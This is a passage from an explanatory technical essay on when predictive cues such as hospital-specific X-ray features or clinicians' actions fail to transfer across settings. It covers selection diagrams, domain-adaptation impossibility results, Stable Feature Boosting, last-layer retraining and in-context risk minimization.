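When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, and the network did much worse in Indiana than at the training hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Pooling hospitals may still have been worthwhile. In the original comparison, the network trained on both sources had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, although the margins of error overlap.

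Covering the metal tokens would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error. Pneumonia rates also differed between those departments, at 41% and 33%, so even a model built for one hospital could use this kind of cue.

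### Cues in current medical models

Much larger models have since replaced these networks, but many still recognize the hospital. Developers pretrain these *pathology foundation models* on large collections of tissue images, then adapt them to tasks such as diagnosing cancer. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it examined strongly represented the medical center an image came from. Cancer classifiers built on these models tended to confuse images with others from the same center, so the cue affected diagnoses. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the center could be predicted from nine of the ten with 93% to 99% accuracy.

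Developers can now reduce this dependence considerably. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers 34 medical centers and scores whether a model groups images by biology or by center. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported that further training raised every tested model's score by between 0.05 and 0.37, and that the scores converged toward about 0.9. The models lost little of their ability to separate tissue classes, although a measure of that ability fell for every model on one of the three datasets. Suppressing these cues makes sense here because a center's stains and scanners are informative about a tumor only through which patients the center sees.

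Doctors' actions also remain strong cues. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites models that used only administrative data and the activity of care teams in 43 million hospitalizations. They performed almost as well as published models with full records, even without test results, vital signs or notes. The paper also discusses a widely used program from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning lowered this to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so the program apparently added little to what doctors already suspected.

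The updated version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. According to Yang and colleagues, the range falls only to 0.80 to 0.90 if the evaluation stops at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They caution that stopping early also changes the mix of patients, so the difference doesn't measure how much the program relies on doctors' judgment. They also note that doctors may suspect sepsis before they order anything. The new version also trains on each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, so hospitals don't need to have the same ordering habits.

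### Selection diagrams

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give a formal method for deciding which findings carry over from one setting to another. They call a finding *transportable* if we can compute it for the new setting from what we know about the old one and what we can observe in the new one. They mainly study the effects of treatments, but the method also works for predictions.

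The method starts with a causal diagram, which has arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A *selection diagram* adds a node S pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving S off a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

A cue c then predicts an outcome y equally well in both settings,

P*(y | c) = P(y | c), where the star marks the new setting,

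if knowing c blocks every path between S and y. Paths can run along arrows in either direction, and two rules determine what blocks them:

- If an arrow on the path leads out of a variable, knowing that variable blocks the path.
- If both arrows on the path point into a variable, it blocks the path by itself, but knowing the variable, or something it affects, removes the block.

The second rule is less intuitive. Two coin tosses are unrelated, but if we know that at least one came up tails and see that the first was heads, we can conclude that the second was tails.

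In the pneumonia case, asthma affects both care and death, and care affects death. If two hospitals differ only in how they assign care, S points to care:

S → care → death, asthma → care, asthma → death.

Knowing that a patient has asthma doesn't block the path S → care → death, so the asthma rule may fail at the second hospital. Knowing the care as well does block it. The other path, S → care ← asthma → death, passes through asthma, which we also know. The death rate for each combination of asthma and care therefore carries over, and the second hospital can combine those rates with its own practice:

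P*(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) · P*(care | asthma), summing over types of care.

This is the calculation behind 20 − 15k. If care stays the same, the diagram needs no S node and the original rule carries over unchanged. Using the model to decide admissions means the diagram needs an S node at care, even if the hospital and its patients stay the same.

A single unrecorded factor can make the calculation wrong. Suppose doctors also consider how ill a patient looks, but the record leaves this out. Severity then affects both care and death, so conditioning on care opens the path S → care ← severity → death. For example, a hospital with few intensive-care beds might reserve them for the sickest patients. Its intensive-care patients would die more often than those elsewhere, even with equally effective treatment.

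To decide whether to admit an asthmatic patient, the hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent the patient home regardless of the usual reasons. Pearl and Bareinboim write the probability of death in that case as P(death | do(home), asthma). To test whether this probability carries over to another hospital, we delete every arrow into care, because the decision replaces the usual process. This disconnects S, so the result of a randomized trial at one hospital would apply at the other, even if severity is unrecorded. But a trial that sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia home would hardly be ethical, and the existing records can't replace it.

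A cue can remain reliable after people intervene to change it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a drug trial in which cholesterol predicts heart disease, after which companies start selling other products that lower cholesterol. These products change what determines people's cholesterol levels. But if cholesterol affects heart disease and no hidden factor affects both, a given level still indicates the same risk among people on the same treatment. Fever, by contrast, is an effect of infection, so once patients take a fever-reducing drug, a normal temperature is weaker evidence that they are healthy.

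### Three questions about a cue

The diagrams suggest asking what produces the link between a cue and the outcome, whether that process exists in the new setting, and whether acting on the prediction would change it.

| Cue | What produces the link | Where it should hold | Possible effect of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, for survival | Intensive care | Hospitals with similar care | Sending patients home removes their protection |
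| A blood test at 4 a.m., for death | Doctors' concern | Hospitals with similar ordering habits | Alerts could prompt night tests for healthier patients |
| The look of a hospital's X-rays, for pneumonia | Different pneumonia rates | The training hospitals, while the rates last | Little, since a diagnosis doesn't change the scanner |
| A chest tube, for a collapsed lung | Treatment after diagnosis | Most hospitals, for treated patients | Missed cases go without treatment |

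The chest tube example shows that a new setting can be the same hospital at an earlier point in a patient's care. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on such signs of medical practice might generalize well and still have little clinical use. Yang, Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend asking before deployment whether the information a model relies on will be available when doctors most need help. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't answer that question if all the test patients had already received treatment.

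### When nobody knows the diagram

All this requires knowing the diagram, and developers rarely do. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method assumes enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. They defend the method partly by saying that it makes assumptions explicit. A hospital that adopts a model without drawing a diagram still assumes that nothing important differs.

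Data alone may not be enough to choose the right causal diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people have different language skills. The skills don't affect the treatment or its outcome, but they reflect age, which neither city recorded. The recorded data fit two explanations. New Yorkers may differ in age, in which case the Los Angeles result may need adjusting, or they may be the same age and learn the skills earlier, in which case the result applies as it stands.

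Even the asthma explanation leaves some doubt about where the cue would hold. Caruana (2017) gives a second reason for the low death rate, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. That advantage could persist at a hospital that stopped sending them to intensive care. How badly the cue would fail there depends on how much each factor lowers the death rate.

With images, developers may not know that the cue exists. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after their network had learned to tell the departments apart.

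A partial diagram can be useful, mainly for rejecting cues. One plausible S node with an open path to the outcome is a good reason to doubt a cue, even if the rest of the diagram is unknown. A reason of this kind was enough to decide against using the asthma rule for admissions. Justifying trust in a cue is much harder, because it means assuming that no such path exists. To treat Nastl and Hardt's causal labels as a reliable guide to stability, one would have to know that this assumption was true.

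A developer can also test an explanation by checking its predictions. If the X-ray networks were relying on differences in pneumonia rates, equalizing the rates should have closed the gap between hospitals, and it did. If intensive care protects asthmatic patients, those who didn't receive it should have died more often. Comparing patients who did and didn't receive it is a less reliable test, since doctors may have sent only the mildest cases home.

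## Can a system check a cue without being told the right answers?

When nobody can explain why a cue works, the remaining option is to test it in the new environment. A deployed system usually has many inputs from that environment but no labels. Inputs alone can't show how the labels depend on them, but if the system has another, reliable cue, it can use the inputs to learn a lot about the first one.

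### What unlabeled inputs leave open

Suppose a system is given only the colors of the digits in Colored MNIST. Color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the normal environment and 10% in the reversed one, but about half the digits are red in both, so the unlabeled data are identical. Any rule's accuracies in the two environments add up to 100%, so no rule can be more than 50% accurate in both.

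Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that the problem persists under assumptions that seem more helpful. Their learner has labeled examples from a training environment and unlabeled examples from a new one. They consider three assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** every input has the same label probabilities in both environments.
- **Similar inputs:** the inputs have nearly the same distribution in both environments.
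- **A shared rule:** some rule that the learner considers has a low error rate in both environments.

Ordinary training is enough when the old and new settings have similar inputs and share a rule. If either condition is missing, the learner can fail even when covariate shift holds. For any learner and any amount of data, there is then a case where the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

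One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0. The new environment contains only the even-numbered points, which might all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1. No point changes its label in either case, because no point occurs in both environments. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Similarly, photographs from a new place hardly ever repeat an image from the training data exactly.

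A common way to use unlabeled inputs is to reweight the training data so that examples resembling the new inputs count more. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The learner must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the system always answers 1. Those answers are all correct if the labels there are still 1 and all wrong if the labels have changed to 0. Ordinary training has the opposite result. The unlabeled inputs can't show which case applies.

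Other methods train a network to produce features that have the same distribution in both environments. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, shows by counterexample that such features and a low training error don't guarantee success. Colored MNIST provides another counterexample, because a network that keeps only color has features with the same distribution everywhere and gets only 15% of its training images wrong, but fails when the colors reverse.

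Unlabeled inputs help under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where most of the examples a learner needs can be unlabeled ones from the new environment, although the total number needed still grows with the number of possible inputs.

### Using one cue to test another

Now let the system see shape as well, which is right 75% of the time in every environment. Shape and color agree when both are right or both are wrong. They are independent given the label, so if v is the validity of color,

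agreement = 0.75v + 0.25(1 − v) = 0.25 + 0.5v.

Rearranging gives

v = (agreement − 0.25) / 0.5.

The cues agree on 70% of images when color is 90% valid and on 30% when it is 10% valid. The system can measure agreement without labels, so it can use the agreement rate to calculate how valid color is.

A system doesn't need many images to tell these two environments apart. An agreement is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely in the normal environment as in the reversed one, and a disagreement is 3/7 times as likely. Seven agreements and three disagreements therefore multiply the odds that color holds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. A system that started with even odds would put the probability of the normal environment at 97%, well above the 81% at which color becomes worth following. A system that started at 10% would only reach 77%, so it should still answer by shape.

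The system needs about 30 unlabeled images to identify the environment as reliably as it would with five labeled ones. If the validity of color could have any value, the system has to estimate it, and 1,000 unlabeled images give a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Stable Feature Boosting

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues extend this idea to features that a network learns from images. Their method, *Stable Feature Boosting*, makes three assumptions about the new environment. The stable features must have the same relation to the label as in training, and they must carry some information about it. The stable and unstable features must also be *complementary*, meaning independent of each other given the label. The method has five steps:

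1. In the training environments, train a network to produce two sets of features. One penalty, such as the one from invariant risk minimization (IRM), encourages the first set to be stable. Another encourages the two sets to be complementary.
2. Calibrate the predictor that uses the stable features, so that answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.
3. In the new environment, use this predictor to give every unlabeled input a *pseudo-label*, a prediction that stands in for the missing label.
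4. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Correct the second classifier for errors in the pseudo-labels, and combine it with the stable predictor.

For the correction, let u be the unstable features and ŷ the pseudo-label. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the probabilities that the pseudo-label is right when the true label is 0 and 1. Then

P(y = 1 | u) = (P(ŷ = 1 | u) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

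The system can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without labels, because a calibrated predictor's confidence shows how often it is right. If the pseudo-labels in Colored MNIST follow shape alone, both values are 0.75, and for images whose color points to 1 the formula becomes (agreement − 0.25) / 0.5 again. Without this correction, a color cue that is 90% valid would appear only 70% valid. Since shape is 75% valid, the system would keep following shape whenever the two disagreed.

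The combination rule is easiest to write with odds, where s stands for the stable features:

odds(y = 1 | s, u) = odds(y = 1 | s) · odds(y = 1 | u) / odds(y = 1).

Suppose shape and color both point to label 1 in the reversed environment. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of that label, and color gives odds of 1 to 9. The labels are equally common, so the combined odds are the product, 1 to 3, and the system answers 0. Dividing by the base-rate odds matters when one label is rarer, because each predictor's odds already include the base rate and multiplying them counts it twice. For example, if 10% of patients are ill and each of two complementary signs alone raises the probability of illness to 50%, the two together raise it to 90%.

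Eastwood, Singh and colleagues prove two main theorems about the method. The first is that these formulas are exact for two labels under the assumptions. The second is that the combined predictor approaches the best possible predictor for those features as unlabeled data accumulates, provided the second classifier learns to predict the pseudo-labels.

They also give an example in which a stable cue is not enough without complementarity. Suppose two fair coins, S and U, are tossed. In one environment, the label is 1 only if both land heads. In the other, it is 1 only if S lands heads and U lands tails. S is stable because in both environments the label is 1 half the time when S lands heads and never when it lands tails. The tosses also have the same distribution in both environments, but heads on U makes label 1 more likely in the first and rules it out in the second.

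The assumptions also limit which cues the method can make usable. If there are no hidden factors, an unstable cue that adds information must be an effect of the label. Color in Colored MNIST meets this condition because the dataset's creators chose it to match the label. Asthma doesn't meet it as a cue for death from pneumonia, because death doesn't cause asthma.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

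Pseudo-labels that are right 75% of the time can train a second classifier that is right 90% of the time, because the second classifier can't use shape. When shape gives a wrong pseudo-label, nothing about the color identifies the mistake, so the classifier can't learn to copy it. It can only learn that, say, 70% of red digits have pseudo-label 1. The best answer for red digits is then 1, which is right 90% of the time.

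A much weaker teacher would also work. If shape were right 55% of the time, the cues would agree on 54% of images in the normal environment and 46% in the reversed one. The system could still use this difference to estimate the validity of color, but it would need about 30 times as many images to be equally precise. If shape were right only 50% of the time, the cues would agree on half the images however valid color was, and the method would fail.

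The second classifier has to learn separately. A combined predictor trained on the pseudo-labels could ignore color and still fit them as well as possible, because the stable predictor already matches its own pseudo-labels. Complementary cues also let a system start using information that wasn't available in training. For example, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues suggest that a diabetes model based on age and genetics could learn to use glucose levels from unlabeled patients.

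### Results on images

On Colored MNIST with reversed colors, Stable Feature Boosting raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, while a network trained on true labels from that environment reached 89.9%. The next table gives accuracies for environments with different color validities. "Self-trained" means the researchers retrained the whole network on its own pseudo-labels.

| Validity of color | Ordinary training | Ordinary, self-trained | IRM | IRM, self-trained | Stable Feature Boosting |
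|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 30.1% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 9.9% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

Self-training after ordinary training strengthened the network's reliance on color whether or not color was valid. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) calls this risk confirmation bias and says researchers often try to reduce it by keeping only confident pseudo-labels. For a model that follows color in the reversed environment, that filter would raise pseudo-label accuracy only from 10% to 25%. Such a model is most confident when shape and color agree, and in those cases both are usually wrong.

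Self-training after IRM did nearly as well as Stable Feature Boosting when color was informative in either direction, so much of the benefit came from starting with a stable predictor. Stable Feature Boosting did better when color was uninformative. In a separate comparison of its parts, accuracy in the reversed environment was 78.0% without correction or calibration, 84.9% with both, and 88.7% after five rounds in which the improved predictor supplied new pseudo-labels.

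These results depend on having found the stable features first. As in other studies of this dataset, the researchers chose the training settings using accuracy in the test environment, but they chose the adaptation settings using only the training environments. They also switched off the complementarity penalty because they knew shape and color were complementary.

Gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adaptation raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in each hidden environment. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%, while ordinary training and IRM both reached 90.2%. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues expect the method to help only where stable features have an advantage over ordinary training, and stable features had no advantage on these slides.

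The method also reached 88.6% on an artificial dataset where the two inputs aren't complementary, but this doesn't necessarily mean it tolerates violations of the assumption. The network learns its features from both inputs, so it could use whether they match as a feature, and in that dataset this feature satisfies the assumption exactly.

### When the cues fail together

Agreement between two cues makes them look more valid than they are if both tend to be wrong on the same inputs. For example, a patient with a weakened immune system may have an infection with neither a fever nor a high white blood cell count. A system that used one of these signs to test the other would count such patients as evidence that the signs are reliable.

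Suppose color is right half the time and so carries no information. If its errors were independent of shape's, both cues would be wrong on 12.5% of images. If instead both are wrong on 20%, the cues agree on 65% of images, and the formula gives color a validity of 80%. A system that trusted this estimate would follow color instead of shape, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. Each additional percentage point of images where both cues are wrong raises the estimate by four points.

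Without any assumption about how the errors are related, an agreement rate of 70% is compatible with a color validity anywhere from 45% to 95%. The system could still rule out a complete reversal, but it couldn't determine whether color was a better cue than shape.

Agreement rates can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. If the assumptions hold, shape and color should agree on 25% to 75% of images. But if color is 90% valid and is wrong only on images where shape is also wrong, they agree on 85%, and the formula gives an impossible validity of 120% for color. Stable Feature Boosting caps such estimates at 100%, so a developer would have to check for impossible values separately.

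### When the trusted cue has shifted

The system also has to assume that shape is still right 75% of the time. The table shows what happens if color is 90% valid but shape has become less reliable and the system still uses the 75% figure.

| Actual validity of shape | Agreement | Estimated validity of color | What the system does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 90% | Follows color | 90% |
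| 65% | 62% | 74% | Follows shape | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Follows shape | 50% |
| 25% | 30% | 10% | Reverses color | 10% |

In the last row, shape has reversed and color has not. The unlabeled images would be the same if color had reversed instead, so the impossibility result applies here too. Testing shape in more training environments reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes a similar gap in methods that look for features with the same distribution given the label in every training environment. Those features may not keep that distribution in the new environment.

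A third cue removes the need to know the validity of any of them in advance. If the cues are independent given the label, the agreement rate a between cues with validities v₁ and v₂ satisfies

2a − 1 = (2v₁ − 1)(2v₂ − 1).

Suppose stroke thickness agrees with shape on 60% of images and with color on 66%, while shape and color agree on 70%. The three equations then give (2v − 1)² = 0.64 for color, so color is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The agreement rates would be the same if all three cues were reversed, so the system still needs an assumption, such as that most of its cues are better than chance.

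### Other relationships that might stay fixed

Stable Feature Boosting requires the probability of the label given the stable features to stay the same across environments. A symptom fails this requirement when the illness becomes rarer, even if the illness causes the symptom as often as before. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) instead look for a feature z whose average, given the label and another feature x, is the same in every environment, while allowing the relation between x and the label to change.

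With labels 0 and 1, let g₀(x) and g₁(x) be the averages of z for each label, learned in training, and let m(x) be the average of z among unlabeled inputs in the new environment. Then

P(y = 1 | x) = (m(x) − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x)).

For example, suppose a blood test averages 8 in patients of a certain age who have an illness and 2 in patients of that age who don't. If patients of that age at a new hospital average 3.5, then 25% of them are ill, even if age predicted the illness differently at earlier hospitals. The formula fails if the two averages are equal, and it gives wrong answers if the new hospital's equipment shifts the readings. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, in simulations and on data from an optical device whose conditions researchers can change.

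A more restrictive assumption makes the adjustment simpler. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes that the distribution of inputs changes by the same factor for every label. That factor cancels out, so the system only has to update the base rates of the labels, which it can estimate from unlabeled data. This method would correct the earlier fever example, where the probability of illness given a fever falls from 90% to 32%. It wouldn't detect reversed colors, because the assumption rules them out.

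Adding unlabeled data does little for methods that treat poor pseudo-labels as correct. *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) varied the number and accuracy of pseudo-labels separately. In one set of results, when 60% of the pseudo-labels were right, using 60% of the data instead of 20% raised the score only from 26.0 to 29.7. When 90% were right, the score was 73.8 with just 20% of the data.

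### What a few labels add

A few labels can settle what unlabeled data leave open. If agreement rates show that either color or shape has reversed, but not which one, the system's adapted predictor is right 90% of the time in one case and 10% in the other. As long as these are the only two possibilities, five labeled images are again enough to tell them apart, even if the predictor combines hundreds of features.

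Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a more general version of this problem, in which a model learns from several *weak supervisors*, imperfect sources of labels such as smaller models. Disagreements between supervisors don't reveal the errors they share. In one of their examples, two worlds produce identical unlabeled data, but the best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. For the linear learners they analyze, the number of true labels needed to choose good weights depends on how many directions the unlabeled data leave unresolved. The number of unresolved directions is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however many features the learner uses.

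Labels can also change how much weight a trained network gives its features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, which turns features into an answer. They train the new layer on a small labeled set in which the unstable cue is uninformative. For Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this set has equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

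| Dataset | Unstable cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair color) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words such as "no" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The method works because the networks had learned the useful features anyway. In one test by Kirichenko and colleagues, every bird in the training data appeared on its usual background. The network's accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

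Suppressing the cue lowers average accuracy because the average weights the groups as in the training data, where the cue usually holds. A last layer trained on a balanced set learns that the background is uninformative. A developer with labeled data from the new environment can instead train the last layer on that data, so that it learns how well the cue predicts the label there, even if the relationship has reversed. Kirichenko and colleagues cite concurrent work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that got strong results this way.

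Retraining the last layer can't recover features that the network never learned. In another experiment, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit predicted the training label perfectly, a new last layer trained on the network's features couldn't distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy. This problem largely disappeared when the digit predicted the label 99% of the time.

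According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later removed the method's need for a balanced set by weighting withheld training examples by the network's loss on them. Developers then have less need to know the unstable cue in advance, but they still need some examples where the cue fails. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift, so retraining the last layer isn't always best.

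## Can a model be trained to infer from context which cues apply?

Stable Feature Boosting tests an unstable cue with a formula that its designers derived in advance. A model can instead learn from data how to test its cues. Developers train it on many environments, across which a cue's validity varies. With each input, they also give it a sample of unlabeled inputs from the same environment, called the *context*.

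Suppose that in Colored MNIST, color is right 90% of the time in half the training environments and 10% of the time in the other half. Ordinary training must give color the same weight in every environment. Color is right 50% of the time overall, so the best weight is zero, and the model scores 75% by using shape. A model that sees context can also use how often shape and color agree, which is on 70% of images in the normal environments and 30% in the reversed ones. It can learn from the training labels that color is usually right where the cues mostly agree and usually wrong where they mostly disagree. It can then follow color in the normal environments, reverse it in the others and score 90% in both, without being told which cue is stable. It could learn this pattern even if shape and color tended to fail on the same images, as long as agreement rates still differed between the two kinds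 of environment.

### Marginal transfer learning

An ordinary classifier is a function f(x) of the input x. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning a function f(P, x), where P is the distribution of inputs in the current environment. The method is called *marginal* transfer learning because the distribution of inputs without their labels is known in statistics as the marginal distribution.

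Their main example is a blood test that measures several properties of each cell. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukemia, someone has to pick out the lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. The measurements vary between patients, so no fixed boundary around the lymphocytes works for everyone, but an expert can draw one for each patient after looking at a plot of all that patient's cells. Each patient is an environment, and the training data are cells from past patients, labeled by experts.

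Blanchard and colleagues prove that a predictor f(P, x), which uses the input distribution P as well as the input x, can match the best predictor for each environment without any labels from it. This requires that P determine P(y | x), so two environments with the same input distribution must also have the same relation between inputs and labels. The experts who sort blood cells already rely on this assumption, since they see only unlabeled cells. The theory also assumes that new environments come from the same population as the training ones.

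### In-Context Risk Minimization

Earlier versions of marginal transfer learning compressed the context into one summary, which can lose details of individual examples. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which can look back at each earlier input separately. Their method, *In-Context Risk Minimization* (ICRM), repeats three steps in training:

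1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of inputs x₁, …, x_t from it.
2. Predict each label y_j from x_j and the earlier inputs x₁, …, x_{j−1}. The network doesn't see the earlier labels.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its total loss over the sequence.

In a new environment, inputs arrive one at a time, and each joins the context for the next.

The first input has no context, so the best prediction for it is the one ordinary training is meant to produce. Gupta and colleagues prove that as the context grows, the loss in the training environments approaches that of the best environment-specific predictor, provided the context eventually reveals everything about the environment that matters for the label.

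In Colored MNIST, a model could quickly infer from context which cue applies. Suppose 90% of the training environments are normal. With no context, an ideal model would follow color. After a single image on which shape and color disagree, the probability that the environment is normal falls from 90% to 79%, and the model should switch to shape. Once disagreements outnumber agreements by five, which takes 12 or 13 images on average in a reversed environment, it should predict the opposite of what color indicates.

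The guarantee is weaker for environments outside the training set. Gupta and colleagues assume that the features follow a normal distribution for each label. An algorithm can then find two clusters in unlabeled inputs, but it can't tell from those inputs alone which label belongs to which cluster. To decide, it can compare the new environment with each training environment and with a label-swapped copy of each. It labels the clusters correctly if the closest match is an unswapped environment. Suppose a blood test averages 2 in healthy people and 8 in ill people at the training hospitals. If the clusters at a new hospital are around 4 and 10, the algorithm correctly labels the higher cluster as ill. If the new hospital used a test on which ill people score low, the algorithm would get nearly everyone wrong.

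### The same input in two environments

One of the paper's examples shows how context can change the right answer for an identical input. The outcome depends on one feature of the individual and on the environment's average of another:

y = α·x₁ + β·μ₂ + noise, where μ₂ is the average of x₂ in the environment.

For example, y could be a pupil's exam score, x₁ hours of study, x₂ family income and μ₂ the average family income at the school. Two pupils with the same study hours and family income then have different expected scores if their schools have different average incomes. A model given data on only one pupil has to use that pupil's family income as a stand-in for the school's average.

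If study and income are correlated, this also distorts the weight on study. Let α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose average study time is the same at every school. Within schools, study and income each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Average income has variance 1 across schools. Least squares on the pooled data then gives study a weight of 0.43 and the pupil's own income a weight of 1.14. The correct weights are 1 on study, 0 on the pupil's own income and 2 on the school's average income. A model can estimate that average from the other pupils in the context.

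### Results with and without context

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image datasets. Each environment was a writer for the handwritten characters, an angle for the rotated digits, a hospital for the Camelyon17 tissue slides, and a type of image corruption for the small photographs. The table shows average accuracy in new environments. For the last column, they mixed images from all environments in the training sequences, so the model couldn't use context to tell what was distinctive about any one environment.

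| Dataset | Ordinary training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 context images | Mixed training, 100 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tissue slides | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

Context helped with handwriting. Most of the gain came from the first 25 images, which raised accuracy to 87.2%. With 100 images, accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.8% to 70.6%. Mixing the environments in training removed most of the benefit, so the network was probably using information about the writer. Gupta and colleagues also found that when the network classified a character resembling a sideways 2, it gave weight to other 2s in the sequence.

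The gains on tissue slides and corrupted photographs must have another source, because they appeared without context and persisted despite the mixing. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The tissue result may also be partly due to a weak baseline, since ordinary training reached 90.2% on Camelyon17 in the Stable Feature Boosting experiments.

### When context can help

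Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, prove that context can improve predictions only if two conditions hold:

- Knowing the environment would improve the prediction of the label, given the input.
- The context helps identify the environment, beyond what the input already reveals.

The two conditions are also sufficient if the context completely identifies the environment, but otherwise they may not be. Suppose the context reveals a hospital's scanner brand, but the relation between image and disease depends only on the hospital's admission policy, which is unrelated to the brand. Both conditions hold, but the context doesn't help.

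Covariate shift fails the first condition because the label depends on the input in the same way everywhere. Chest X-rays can fail the second. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from a single image, so a network trained on images from those hospitals can already treat each hospital differently without context.

A developer can check both conditions with ordinary models by measuring whether the environment's name improves predictions of the label and whether context improves predictions of the environment. PACS failed both checks, because one picture was enough to tell a sketch from a photograph and knowing the style didn't improve classification. On OfficeHome, a similar collection of everyday objects, a single picture didn't reveal the environment, but knowing the environment still didn't improve classification. A context method can't be expected to beat ordinary training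 on such datasets. The checks can mislead if the models fit poorly. A straight line fitted to a curved relation, for instance, may appear to benefit from the environment's name even if the relation is the same in every environment.

### Recognizing a new environment

A context model may behave unpredictably when the context is unlike anything in training. Müller and colleagues also use the context to detect such cases. Their network summarizes a set of inputs, and they measure the distance from that summary to its nearest neighbors among the training summaries. They treat the environment as new if the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that a chosen percentage of familiar sets fall below it.

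They used this test on Colored MNIST to choose between an ordinary model and one that uses only shape. In training, color was valid 80% and 90% of the time.

| Model | Familiar environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Chosen by a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
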